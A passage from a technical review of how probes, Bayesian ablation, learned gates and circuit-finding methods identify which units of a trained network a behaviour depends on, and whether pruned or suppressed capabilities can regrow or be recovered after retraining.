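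Newer experiments with different methods also find a gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but swapping those parts between images did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count much less accurately, yet swapping the same parts did change the answer. Selecting only the parts a probe reads well would therefore have missed some of what the network was using.

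Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested Gemma-2-9B on true-or-false questions it was told to answer wrongly. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists, although chance would predict fewer than one. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Choosing features by activation as well as alignment nearly tripled the number of flipped answers, which fits Hayne and colleagues' finding about activity.

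Probe rankings sometimes identify neurons that strongly affect a network's output. In *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), ablating the neurons that best represented a confounding variable changed a network's estimate of a treatment effect considerably more than ablating random neurons did. A probe can therefore supply candidates, but identifying the units a behaviour depends on requires a causal test, such as learning gates on the frozen network.

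### What probes are still useful for

Probes run quickly enough to try on many properties and layers. Stańczak and colleagues report that their Poisson probe took minutes or even seconds for grammatical number in English on one graphics card, while retraining a probe for every subset of neurons took hours.

Probes can also detect information that the network's output no longer reveals after a behaviour has stopped. The researcher must fit a new probe to the altered activations, because the old one may fail only because the direction it read was removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) finds that removing a probe's direction does not remove the information it read, and recommends fitting a new probe before interpreting any ablation result.

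*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to erase information about truth at one layer of a model. New probes could still recover the information afterwards, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives between 0.5 and 0.6. The model's behaviour did not change, but because the erasure had failed, this was no evidence that the model didn't use the information.

If a new probe succeeds on a pruned network, the network still contains information related to the capability, but it may not be able to use that information again. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence of removal, because the information might survive in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

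## Evidence from switching units off in a trained network

Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on a unit by switching the unit off. Several methods do this for many combinations of units without changing the trained weights. Bayesian ablation comes closest to giving true inclusion probabilities, but researchers have tried it only on a small network. For language models, they use learned gates, which find units that matter, but the gate values are rarely probabilities. Repeated runs also often select different units, because several sets of units can support the same behaviour.

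### Bayesian ablation

Imagine that someone switched off some of a network's units at random and the network still did its task. Which units did they probably leave on? Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, answer this with Bayes' rule:

P(pattern | success) = P(success | pattern) × P(pattern) / P(success)

A pattern lists which units are on and which are off. A unit's inclusion probability is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all patterns in which it is on. Nam and colleagues published the conference version in April 2026.

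They tested the method on a small network that predicts facts about animals. It takes one of 350 animals and one of 36 kinds of question, such as what category the animal belongs to or how it behaves, and its outputs are 2,896 possible features. The network represents the kind of question, which they call the task, in a layer of 24 units. They switched off only units in this layer, but that still leaves 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, on-off patterns to try on each task.

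Most features are false of any given animal, so a network that always answered "no" would usually be right. Nam and colleagues therefore multiply the share of true features that the network gets right by the share of false ones it gets right, and take the square root. A network that always answers "no" then scores zero.

Using this score directly as the probability of success hardly separates good patterns from bad ones, because a pattern that scores 0.95 would be only 1.9 times as probable as one that scores 0.50. Nam and colleagues instead weight each pattern by its odds of success, r/(1 − r), where r is the score, which raises the ratio to 19. If switching off one unit always lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50, that unit's inclusion probability is 0.66 with plain scores and 0.95 with odds.

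The odds version is no longer a strict application of Bayes' rule, but Nam and colleagues defend it by its results. The spread of the posterior tracked the order in which the network had learned its tasks when they used odds, but not when they used plain scores. They also considered treating all 1,013,600 of the network's predictions as separate trials, but a few nearly perfect patterns would have received all the probability.

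As a result, these inclusion probabilities do not grow with the number of examples, unlike spike-and-slab ones. A longer test makes the score more precise but does not give it more weight, so the probability reflects how much a unit affects success.

### Importance and dependence between units

Nam and colleagues define a unit's *importance* as 1 − H, where H is the entropy of its inclusion probability in bits. Importance is 0 when the inclusion probability is 0.5 and rises to 1 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. A unit with an inclusion probability of 0.95 has an importance of 0.71. A unit that harms performance also has high importance, because its inclusion probability is close to 0.

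Across ten trained copies of the network, the correlation between a unit's importance and its activity was 0.66, so activity explains less than half of the variation in importance. Many highly active units had little effect on success, and picking units by activity alone would include a lot of these.

Nam and colleagues also measured how much the units depend on one another. If every unit mattered independently, the entropy of the whole pattern would equal the sum of the individual units' entropies. It was 4.6% lower on average, and they conclude that the units work mostly independently.

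A 4.6% drop is still compatible with a lot of redundancy. Suppose the odds of success are 19 if at least one of two units is on and 1 if both are off. Each unit then has an inclusion probability of 0.66, and the entropy of the pair is only 9.4% below the sum of the two units' separate entropies. Irrelevant units make the percentage drop smaller, since they add entropy but no dependence. A layer with six such pairs and twelve irrelevant units would show a drop of 4.5%, even though half of its units had a perfect substitute.

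They also found that knowing a particular unit was active reduced the uncertainty about which task the network had performed by about 4%, while knowing the whole pattern of active units reduced it by 83%. Most units therefore contribute to many tasks, so zeroing one to stop a single task would probably impair other tasks.

### What the uniform prior does

Nam and colleagues give every on/off pattern of units the same prior probability, so each unit has a prior inclusion probability of 0.5. An irrelevant unit's posterior inclusion probability therefore stays near 0.5, whereas with a sparse prior of 0.01 it would stay near 0.01.

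A sparse prior would also lower the inclusion probabilities of units that matter. The unit whose removal cuts the score from 0.95 to 0.50 would have its inclusion probability fall from 0.95 to 0.16, so it would be dropped under the median probability rule. Its probability would still be 16 times its prior, so it would stand out clearly from the irrelevant units.

The importance measure works only with the uniform prior. With a prior inclusion probability of 0.01, an irrelevant unit would have an importance of 0.92. For any non-uniform prior, the right measure is how far the inclusion probability has moved from the prior.

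The prior also determines which damaged networks get the most weight. Under the uniform prior, the average pattern has 12 of the 24 units on, so a unit's inclusion probability depends largely on what the unit does when much of the layer is missing. This can reveal units that substitute for each other, which switching off one unit at a time would miss. But it may also give high probabilities to units that the intact network could lose without harm.

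The exact calculation took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor, and each additional unit would double the number of patterns. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to generate patterns by switching off one unit at a time and deciding when to stop, aiming for it to produce each pattern in proportion to its odds of success. This approach needed about 1% of the computation and closely matched the exact posterior, with small but statistically detectable differences. They warn that the training becomes much harder as the number of units grows, and they have not tried it on a language model.

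### Learned gates

An approach that needs less computation attaches a gate to each unit and adjusts all the gates by gradient descent. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced the most widely used kind, the *hard-concrete* gate. This gate can reach exactly 0, whereas the soft indicators described earlier can only get close.

For each gate, the computer draws a soft indicator s with the earlier formula, in which u is a random number between 0 and 1. A trainable number a takes the place of the log-odds ln(γ/(1 − γ)), and the temperature is 2/3. The computer then calculates

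gate = 1.2s − 0.1, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

Stretching s to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipping the result to between 0 and 1 allows exact zeros and ones, while the values in between still provide a gradient. When a = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a gate value of 0, u = 0.3 gives 0.16, and u = 0.9 gives 1. The probability that the gate is not zero is 1/(1 + exp(−(a + 1.6))), which is 0.83 when a = 0.

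Training minimises the average loss per example plus λ times the expected number of weights behind non-zero gates. Louizos and colleagues trained the weights together with the gates because they wanted smaller networks. On handwritten digits, using one λ for the whole network reduced layers of 784, 300 and 100 units to 219, 214 and 100, with an error rate of 1.4%. Using a separate λ for each layer reduced them to 266, 88 and 33, with an error rate of 1.8%. Whether the last layer lost two thirds of its units or none therefore depended on how λ was set.

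After training, each gate takes a fixed value instead of a random one. This value can differ a lot from the probability that the gate is non-zero. When a = 0, the fixed value is 0.5 and the probability is 0.83. When a = −2.4, the fixed value is 0 and the probability is 0.31. A fixed value of 0.5 halves the unit's output on every input, and shouldn't be read as a 50% chance that the network needs the unit.

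### When a gate value is an inclusion probability

Louizos and colleagues show that their objective is the evidence lower bound for a spike-and-slab prior without the penalty for moving an inclusion probability away from its prior. They recommend keeping that penalty if the uncertainty of the gates matters.

A simple on/off gate shows why, with the weights frozen and the other gates held fixed. Let G be the total gain in log-likelihood from switching the unit on. If the prior term is kept, the log-odds of inclusion are the prior log-odds plus G, as in the formula for a gate with no slab. Without the prior term, the objective is linear in the gate's probability, so the best probability is 1 (gate open) if G exceeds the total penalty and 0 (gate closed) otherwise.

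With a prior of 0.01, a total penalty of 4.6 nats puts the cutoff exactly where the inclusion probability is one half:

| Total gain G, in nats | Inclusion probability | Best gate without the prior term |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 1 |

At this penalty, the gates make the same decisions as the median probability rule but give no sign of which ones were close.

Rescaling the loss can also change an inclusion probability, even if the data stay the same. Multiplying the log-likelihood by a constant c makes the log-odds of inclusion equal to the prior log-odds plus cG. With a gain G of 12 nats and a prior of 0.01, halving the log-likelihood lowers the inclusion probability from 0.999 to 0.80, and dividing it by ten lowers it to 0.03.

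This is an easy mistake to make because most software averages the loss over examples. Averaging over 1,000 examples divides the evidence by 1,000, so if the prior term is added without the same scaling, a gain of 12 nats leaves the unit's inclusion probability almost exactly at its prior value. Multiplying the average loss by the number of examples, or dividing the prior term by that number, corrects this.

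With averaging but without the prior term, a penalty of 0.0046 per gate closes any gate whose unit adds less than 0.0046 nats per example, however many examples there are. The gates then select units by the size of their effect, which may be more useful for finding the source of a behaviour, but they no longer measure how strong the evidence is.

Some researchers call gate values probabilities even though the fitting procedure doesn't make them probabilities. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) give every attention head and neuron three coefficients, which they describe as the probabilities that it is unimportant, passes information along or transforms it. They fit the coefficients with a penalised loss, and part of the penalty pushes each coefficient towards 0 or 1. A coefficient of 0.95 may therefore reflect that part of the penalty as much as the data.

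A gate's probability can be read as an approximate inclusion probability if the gate is an on/off switch, the loss is the total negative log-likelihood, and the prior term is included. Even then, the mean-field approximation handles redundant units poorly.

### Subnetworks in BERT

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained hard-concrete gates on the frozen weights of BERT, together with a small classifier on top, to find a subnetwork that could perform a linguistic task. When all the weights of a neuron shared one gate, the subnetwork scored 86.9% at identifying grammatical relations between words, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary probe with one hidden layer.

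They then replaced the weights of BERT's encoder with random ones, keeping only its word embeddings, and searched again. The score for grammatical relations fell to 54.3%, so the original result depended heavily on what BERT had learned. But the score for parts of speech fell only from 93.4% to 87.5%. The search and the classifier can therefore supply much of the ability themselves, so finding a subnetwork that can do a task is weak evidence that the network was already doing it there.

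*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapts the method to study what a model already does. It drops the classifier, compares the gated model's output with the original model's, and puts the gates on activations instead of weights. These changes bring the method much closer to identifying which units a behaviour needs.

### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, applied a gate to every attention head in four frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They first fit the gates without a penalty to make the model predict the correct text as well as possible. From that starting point, they fit the gates twice more, once with a small penalty that pushes them towards 1 and once with a small penalty that pushes them towards 0.

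A head that helps with the task keeps a high gate in both fits, and a head that interferes keeps a low one. The gate of an irrelevant head moves in whichever direction the penalty pushes it. Comparing the fits therefore helps with interpreting a single gate value, which might be high only because nothing pushed it down. The same check would work for inclusion probabilities. If a unit's probability just follows the prior when the prior changes, the data contain little information about that unit.

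On average, 26% of heads helped with questions about syntax, 27% with common sense and 53% with mathematics. Nam, Conklin and colleagues checked these labels by switching heads on and off. Removing the helpful heads made the correct text less probable, removing the interfering ones made it more probable, and removing the irrelevant ones changed little.

The gates also give some direct evidence about removal. The researchers used six word tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun, and presented each task with either ten examples or a written instruction. They fitted gates on five tasks to make the model fail with one kind of prompt and succeed with the other, then tested the gated model on the sixth.

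With plurals as the sixth task, one set of gates lowered accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on examples fell only to 92%. Someone who tested the gated model with instructions alone would have concluded that it could no longer form plurals, although it still could when prompted with examples. The opposite set of gates was less selective. It lowered accuracy on examples from 98% to 0%, but also lowered accuracy on instructions to 21%.

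Researchers have since used the two fits for other behaviours. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), for example, applies them to the heads involved in overconfident errors.

### Whether another run selects the same units

The labels in *Causal Head Gating* changed a lot between random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of ten runs. For syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads in each model helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. The labels were more consistent for mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run. Nam, Conklin and colleagues conclude that each model contains several sets of heads that are each enough for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are on.

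Other methods are unstable too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied methods that look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. To imitate collecting slightly different data, they sampled with replacement from the original examples to make 100 new datasets, and searched for a circuit in each.

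The researchers measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, at which two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Overlap was about 0.8 when they generated fresh examples or reworded the prompts.

Some of this variation comes from the behaviour itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With the faster approximations that most researchers use, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

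The search settings made a larger difference in some cases. On a task where Llama had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Yet the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on similar shares of examples, 20% and 19%.

Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because noise and approximation errors can also cause it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the correct next token is D, to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits, using common tokens for some and rarer ones for others.

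Even for the same kind of token, the average overlap between repeated extractions ranged from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. But the circuits did much the same thing. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of token improved performance on the other kinds almost as much as on that kind. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

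Although the circuits overlapped little, disabling any one of the 75 reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. Stopping the behaviour therefore doesn't require finding a unique circuit, at least for this copying task. However, the circuits were large, containing about 3% of all connections in the largest model and 31% in the smallest, so disabling one might also stop other behaviours.

Keeping whole units can also make an incomplete circuit appear sufficient, because it retains many connections that the search for the circuit rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

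Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a posterior distribution over circuits, and treat the circuits from their resampled datasets as a rough approximation of it. The share of runs that select a unit is worth reporting, but it is not an inclusion probability. If two units are perfect substitutes, a method that ranks units by the damage caused by removing each one alone would miss both in every run, even though its results would be completely stable.

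### The value that replaces an ablated unit

Whether a unit seems necessary also depends on what replaces its output. The choice hardly matters when the weights are free to change, because the next layer's biases can adjust to offset a constant replacement. In a frozen network the biases can't adjust, so placing the spike at zero means choosing zero as the ablation value, and that choice can affect the result.

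Suppose a unit's output is always between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries almost no information about the input, but replacing it with zero shifts everything the next layer receives by about 5. The behaviour may break, and the unit's inclusion probability will then be high. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average, here 5, and will probably show that the unit hardly matters. A gate can do the same if it blends the two values:

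gated output = gate × output + (1 − gate) × average output

A unit's average output can also be a bad replacement. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the next neuron fires if it receives more than 0.5. The average is 1, so mean ablation makes the next neuron fire on every input, which is wrong for 90% of them. Zero ablation keeps that neuron silent, which is wrong for only 10%.

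*Optimal ablation* replaces a unit's output with the constant that leaves the behaviour as intact as possible. On the data used to choose it, this constant never does more damage than zero or the unit's average output. The remaining damage shows how much the behaviour depends on the unit's output varying with the input. Optimal ablation is also the closest of these methods to the spike-and-slab model with free weights.

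The choice of replacement for ablated activations strongly affected circuit accuracy in the Pythia models. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used *resampling ablation*, which replaces an activation with the one the model produces on a corrupted input. With this method, the circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. Circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% when averages were used instead, and the larger models fell to near chance with zeros. Similar circuits could therefore seem nearly sufficient or useless, depending on the replacement.

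Zero is the relevant value for pruning if the engineer is going to set the units to zero. But if zeroing a unit stops a behaviour and optimal ablation does not, the behaviour probably needed only a constant from that unit. A small change to the next layer's biases might then restore the behaviour, so it would be risky to conclude that the capability was stored in the unit.

### Components that take over

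Units can also compensate for one another during an ablation, without any retraining. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated important attention heads, other heads increased their contribution, and they called this the *Hydra effect*. Kevin Wang and colleagues saw similar compensation in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", where the model should answer "Alice".

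Backups make the usual test of switching off one unit at a time unreliable. The test understates the main head's importance because the backup takes over, and it makes the backup appear irrelevant because the main head is still working. A joint posterior can reveal the roles of both heads. In the earlier example of two substitutes under Bayesian ablation, each unit's inclusion probability is 0.5 if the other is on and 0.95 if the other is off. Learned gates may miss this relationship because a penalty on open gates favours keeping one unit and closing the other's gate.

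The results in *S³martCirc* are consistent with this. On a task where GPT-2 completes acronyms, switching off all the units the method selected lowered accuracy by 97.5%. Switching off units chosen by testing each one separately lowered it by 54.7% on average, although this varied widely over three runs. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions that separate tests can miss. Learning the gates jointly can't be the whole explanation, because two other methods that also learn masks did much worse.

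Most gating methods search for units that are sufficient to produce a behaviour, so they may select only one of two substitutes, even though removing the behaviour requires switching off both. To find the rest, one could force the selected units off and fit the gates again, repeating this until no remaining set of units produces the behaviour. One could also fit the gates to make the behaviour fail while preserving everything else, as *Causal Head Gating* does with its two kinds of prompt.

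### Spike-and-slab priors on a trained language model

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits a spike-and-slab prior to groups of weights, or to whole units, in an already trained language model, though one may exist. *Neural Feature Governance* comes closest in its choice of prior, but it covers only small networks.

Two other papers combine neural networks with similar priors for different purposes. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) uses a language model's judgements about which variables in a dataset are likely to matter to set the prior inclusion probabilities for a separate statistical model. It does not study the language model's own units. *Likelihood-guided Regularization in Attention Based Models* (2025) puts a related prior, with on/off variables, on the weights of attention-based networks. It infers the weights, but does not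 examine which units of a trained model a behaviour needs.

A researcher could do the missing study by adapting an existing algorithm, turning the gates from *Causal Head Gating* into on/off switches, using the total log-likelihood and adding the prior term. Nam, Conklin and colleagues report that their gates take only minutes to fit, even for models with billions of parameters, so computing power should not be the main obstacle. Redundant heads would be harder to handle, because the gates would still be independent.

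## What is left after a unit is set to zero

An engineer can silence a unit by closing a gate on its output, by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, or by deleting it. If the activation function maps zero to zero, as swish and ReLU do, all three methods give the same network output. But each leaves different weights behind, so retraining can have different effects. The rest of the network may still carry information about the behaviour, and experiments on small networks show that this can be enough to restore the behaviour.

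### Closed gates, zeroed weights and deleted units

Setting a unit's gate to 0 leaves its weights unchanged, so setting every gate back to 1 restores the original network. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses gates in this way while it searches for neurons to prune. After the search, the method physically removes the chosen neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.

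Retraining with the gate closed also leaves the unit's weights unchanged, unless it uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient for each incoming weight has the gate as a factor, and the gradient for each outgoing weight has the gated output as a factor, so both gradients are zero. Reopening the gate before any retraining restores the behaviour exactly. After retraining, the unit still responds to its inputs as it did before, but the units around it have changed, so the behaviour may return only in part.

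Weights set to zero can become non-zero again if training continues. He, Kang and colleagues (2018) used this to compress image networks in *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. After each pass through the training data, they zeroed the filters with the smallest weights, then trained for another pass with every filter free to change. The zeroed filters became non-zero again, and they chose a new set to zero. They removed the zeroed filters permanently only at the end of training. A 20-layer network with 10% of its filters pruned this way reached 92.24% accuracy, compared with 92.20% for the unpruned network.

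A deleted unit has no weights left to train, so any recovery must use other units. A mask has the same effect while it stays in place, but if the model file still contains the masked weights, anyone who can edit the file can remove the mask.

| Operation | What remains of the unit | What retraining can do with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Close its gate | All its weights | Nothing until someone reopens the gate |
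| Zero its incoming weights and bias | Its outgoing weights | Regrow the incoming weights, unless their gradient is zero |
| Zero its outgoing weights | Its incoming weights and bias | Regrow the outgoing weights |
| Delete it | Nothing | Nothing |

### How zeroed weights grow back

Consider a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all zero, and which feeds one unit in the next layer. The gradient for its i-th incoming weight is

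error signal × v × ψ′(0) × xᵢ

The error signal is the rate at which the loss rises as the next unit's input rises. The outgoing weight is v, the slope of the activation function at zero is ψ′(0), and the i-th input is xᵢ.

Suppose the error signal is −0.3, the outgoing weight is 2 and the inputs are 1 and 0.5. Swish and GELU, another smooth activation function, both have a slope of 0.5 at zero. The gradients for the incoming weights are −0.3 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.3 and −0.3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives weights of 0.03 and 0.015 and a bias of 0.03. On the same inputs, the neuron now outputs about 0.035 and adds about 0.07 to the next unit's input, which lowers the loss.

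The old incoming weights don't appear in this calculation, so the first step would be the same whether they were (4, −3) or (−1, 6). Only the outgoing weight survives, and it determines where the neuron sends its output but not what it responds to. If the retraining data are unrelated to the old behaviour, the neuron will probably learn a different function. The fact that a zeroed unit becomes active again is therefore not evidence that the old capability has returned.

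*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same gradient to add neurons to a network during training. The method gives each new neuron incoming weights of zero, so that adding it doesn't change the network's output, and chooses the outgoing weights that make the gradient as large as possible. In tests where one small network learned to imitate another, this gave a lower training loss than adding neurons with random weights. Zero incoming weights therefore don't greatly hinder learning, at least when the outgoing weights are well chosen.

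### When zeroed weights stay at zero

The result is different with ReLU, which has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its slope at zero is undefined, so the software has to pick a value. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax all use 0, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) note in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. The gradient for the incoming weights and bias is then zero. The outgoing weights don't change either, because their gradient is the error signal times the neuron's output, which is also zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore can't revive the neuron, and Evci and colleagues had to change ReLU's slope at zero to 1 for their method to work.

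Batch normalisation is probably why the filters that He and colleagues zeroed could regrow in ReLU networks. This step comes between the filter and the ReLU and adds a learned offset. If the offset is positive, the ReLU's input is above zero even when the filter's output is exactly zero.

A swish neuron also stays dead if its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The gradient for the incoming weights contains the outgoing weights as a factor, and the gradient for the outgoing weights contains the neuron's output, so both gradients are zero and the weights don't change.

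The node-selection prior of Jantre and colleagues zeroes only the incoming weights and bias, so pruned units in their swish networks can regrow if the engineer leaves them in place. With the sigmoid function from their regression tests, which has a slope of 0.25 at zero, one step in the example above would give incoming weights of 0.015 and 0.0075 and raise the outgoing weight from 2 to 2.015. A sigmoid unit can regrow even if its outgoing weights are also zero, because its constant output of 0.5 gives those weights a gradient.

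Zeroing only a neuron's outgoing weights is a poor way to remove a capability, because the neuron still responds to the same inputs and retraining only has to reconnect it. If its output is 1 and the error signal is −0.3, one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the outgoing weight from 0 to 0.03. An engineer can zero only the outgoing weights by accident when merging a closed gate into the next layer's weights, since this leaves the incoming weights intact.

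Many language models use a more complicated kind of neuron. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) describes a version called SwiGLU, whose neurons have two sets of incoming weights, w and u:

output = swish(w·x) × (u·x)

According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies swish(w·x) by u·x. If w and u are both zero, the neuron stays dead even though swish has a non-zero slope at zero, because the gradient for w has a factor of u·x and the gradient for u has a factor of swish(w·x), and both factors are zero. If only w is zero and u·x is 0.8, one training step in the earlier example changes w to 0.024 and 0.012, so the engineer has to zero both sets of weights to keep the neuron dead.

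Attention heads are an intermediate case because they can only partly regrow. A head has query and key weights, which determine the positions it reads from, and value weights, which determine what it copies from them. If all of these are zero but the head's output weights remain, the value weights have a non-zero gradient and can regrow. The query and key weights can't, because the gradient of each is multiplied by the other, which is zero. In the usual design, the head could return only as one that averages over all the positions available to it.

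To retrain a zeroed unit, a researcher can give it small random weights. Those weights would contain no information about the old behaviour, so the unit would have to learn any role in that behaviour from the new data or from the information other units still hold.

A revived unit may also learn slowly. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, switched on dormant units while training a network to classify photographs. The new units soon had about the same activity as established ones but received much weaker gradients. The difference in gradients was slight in small, simple networks. Their dormant units had random starting weights and had never been trained, so a pruned unit with useful outgoing weights might do better. Still, the result suggests that much of the early recovery in a large pruned network would come from the units that were not pruned.

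### A feature hidden by one bias

The surviving units may already hold what the behaviour needs. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to calculate exactly what each feature contributes. The network receives 16 numbers, each of which is zero 90% of the time. An encoder compresses them into four numbers, and a decoder with a ReLU on each output estimates the original 16 from those four.

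The 16 features have to share four numbers. In the main experiment, the researchers made two features, A and B, change the four numbers in exactly opposite directions. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to keep its output for B small while still reconstructing the other features.

*AUROC* measures detection of B as the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output for B than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. After suppression, the average AUROC over 100 models was 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias of the output for B, to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815.

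Suppose the value before the ReLU is −0.2 for an input with B and −0.5 for an input with A. The ReLU turns both into 0, so the output is the same for both. Adding 0.4 to the bias changes the values to 0.2 and −0.1, so only the value for B passes through the ReLU. The suppressed network was still calculating a useful score for B, but the bias kept it below the threshold.

The recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. In a separate set of 30 models, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored. Restoring the decoder weights for B but not the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.557, while restoring both recovered the original output exactly.

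Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes the output for B larger but only appears to bring B back. In the example above, the input with B would give 0.2 and the input with A would give 0.5, so the ranking is backwards. Across the 100 models, AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing, and the average output for B was 0.766 even when the input was empty. Testing only on inputs containing B would have made this look like a recovery.

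If a pruned language model starts answering questions about lock picking after retraining, researchers should check that the answers are correct and that the model doesn't give the same answers to unrelated questions.

Restoring the bias worked even when A and B did not point in opposite directions, with an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.82 at each of the 15 angles tested. It was less effective when the network had learned its own encoder during the initial training. In 30 such models, AUROC was 0.795 before suppression, 0.540 after it and 0.658 with the bias restored.

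With GELU instead of ReLU, suppression shrank the typical output for B from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. The output was small enough to look inactive, but it still ranked inputs nearly as well as before, so there was almost nothing to restore.

### What happens when the encoder can change

These results depend on the fixed encoder, which preserves the information about B by construction. Setting the output for B to zero, the closest match to zeroing a unit, also leaves the four numbers in the middle unchanged. In 30 models, removing B's direction from those numbers reduced AUROC for B to 0.499, but it also more than doubled the error for A, which uses the same direction.

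Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder train during suppression, at different speeds relative to the decoder. They measured the size of B's contribution to the middle numbers and trained a linear probe to detect B from them:

| Encoder's learning rate, relative to the decoder's | Size of B's contribution | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.162 | 0.806 |
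| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.511 |

Restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820 when the encoder was fixed. When the encoder trained as fast as the decoder, restoring the bias gave only 0.501, which is about chance, so the score being thresholded was no longer useful.

Even then, some information about B remained. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding random noise to the middle numbers, at a tenth of their typical size before suppression, reduced the tree probe's AUROC to 0.502. The same amount of noise had left it at 0.915 before suppression. The remaining information was therefore faint enough for small disturbances to hide. The recovery tests don't show whether retraining could amplify it, because they restored saved parameters instead of training the network to detect B again.

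A further experiment showed that B had faded mainly because the other 15 outputs were trained with B present in the inputs. Starting from the suppressed models, the researchers unfroze the encoder and trained only those 15 outputs. B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, although nothing in the training penalised the output for B. When they repeated this with B removed from the inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only the output for B reduced the contribution only slightly, to 0.176.

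B had been getting in the way. It was unrelated to the other features, so its contribution disturbed their reconstruction without helping to predict them. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers show that this adds

(σ²/n) · vᵀHv

to the average error, where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, v is B's contribution to the middle numbers, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Halving the contribution cuts this cost to a quarter, so training shrinks it. But a direction that the other outputs ignore costs nothing, and information about B could remain there indefinitely.

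This result is somewhat encouraging for pruning. Further training on other tasks might gradually remove what pruning left behind, provided that the unwanted feature still appears in the inputs and doesn't help with those tasks. If the feature does help, the same training could preserve what is left.

### Logical rules that return

In other small networks, training on unrelated material brought the erased knowledge back. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. A typical formula has four clauses and is true when at least one of them is true. Each clause is true when all four of its variables are true. The researchers treated each clause as a piece of knowledge and tried to erase one while keeping the rest.

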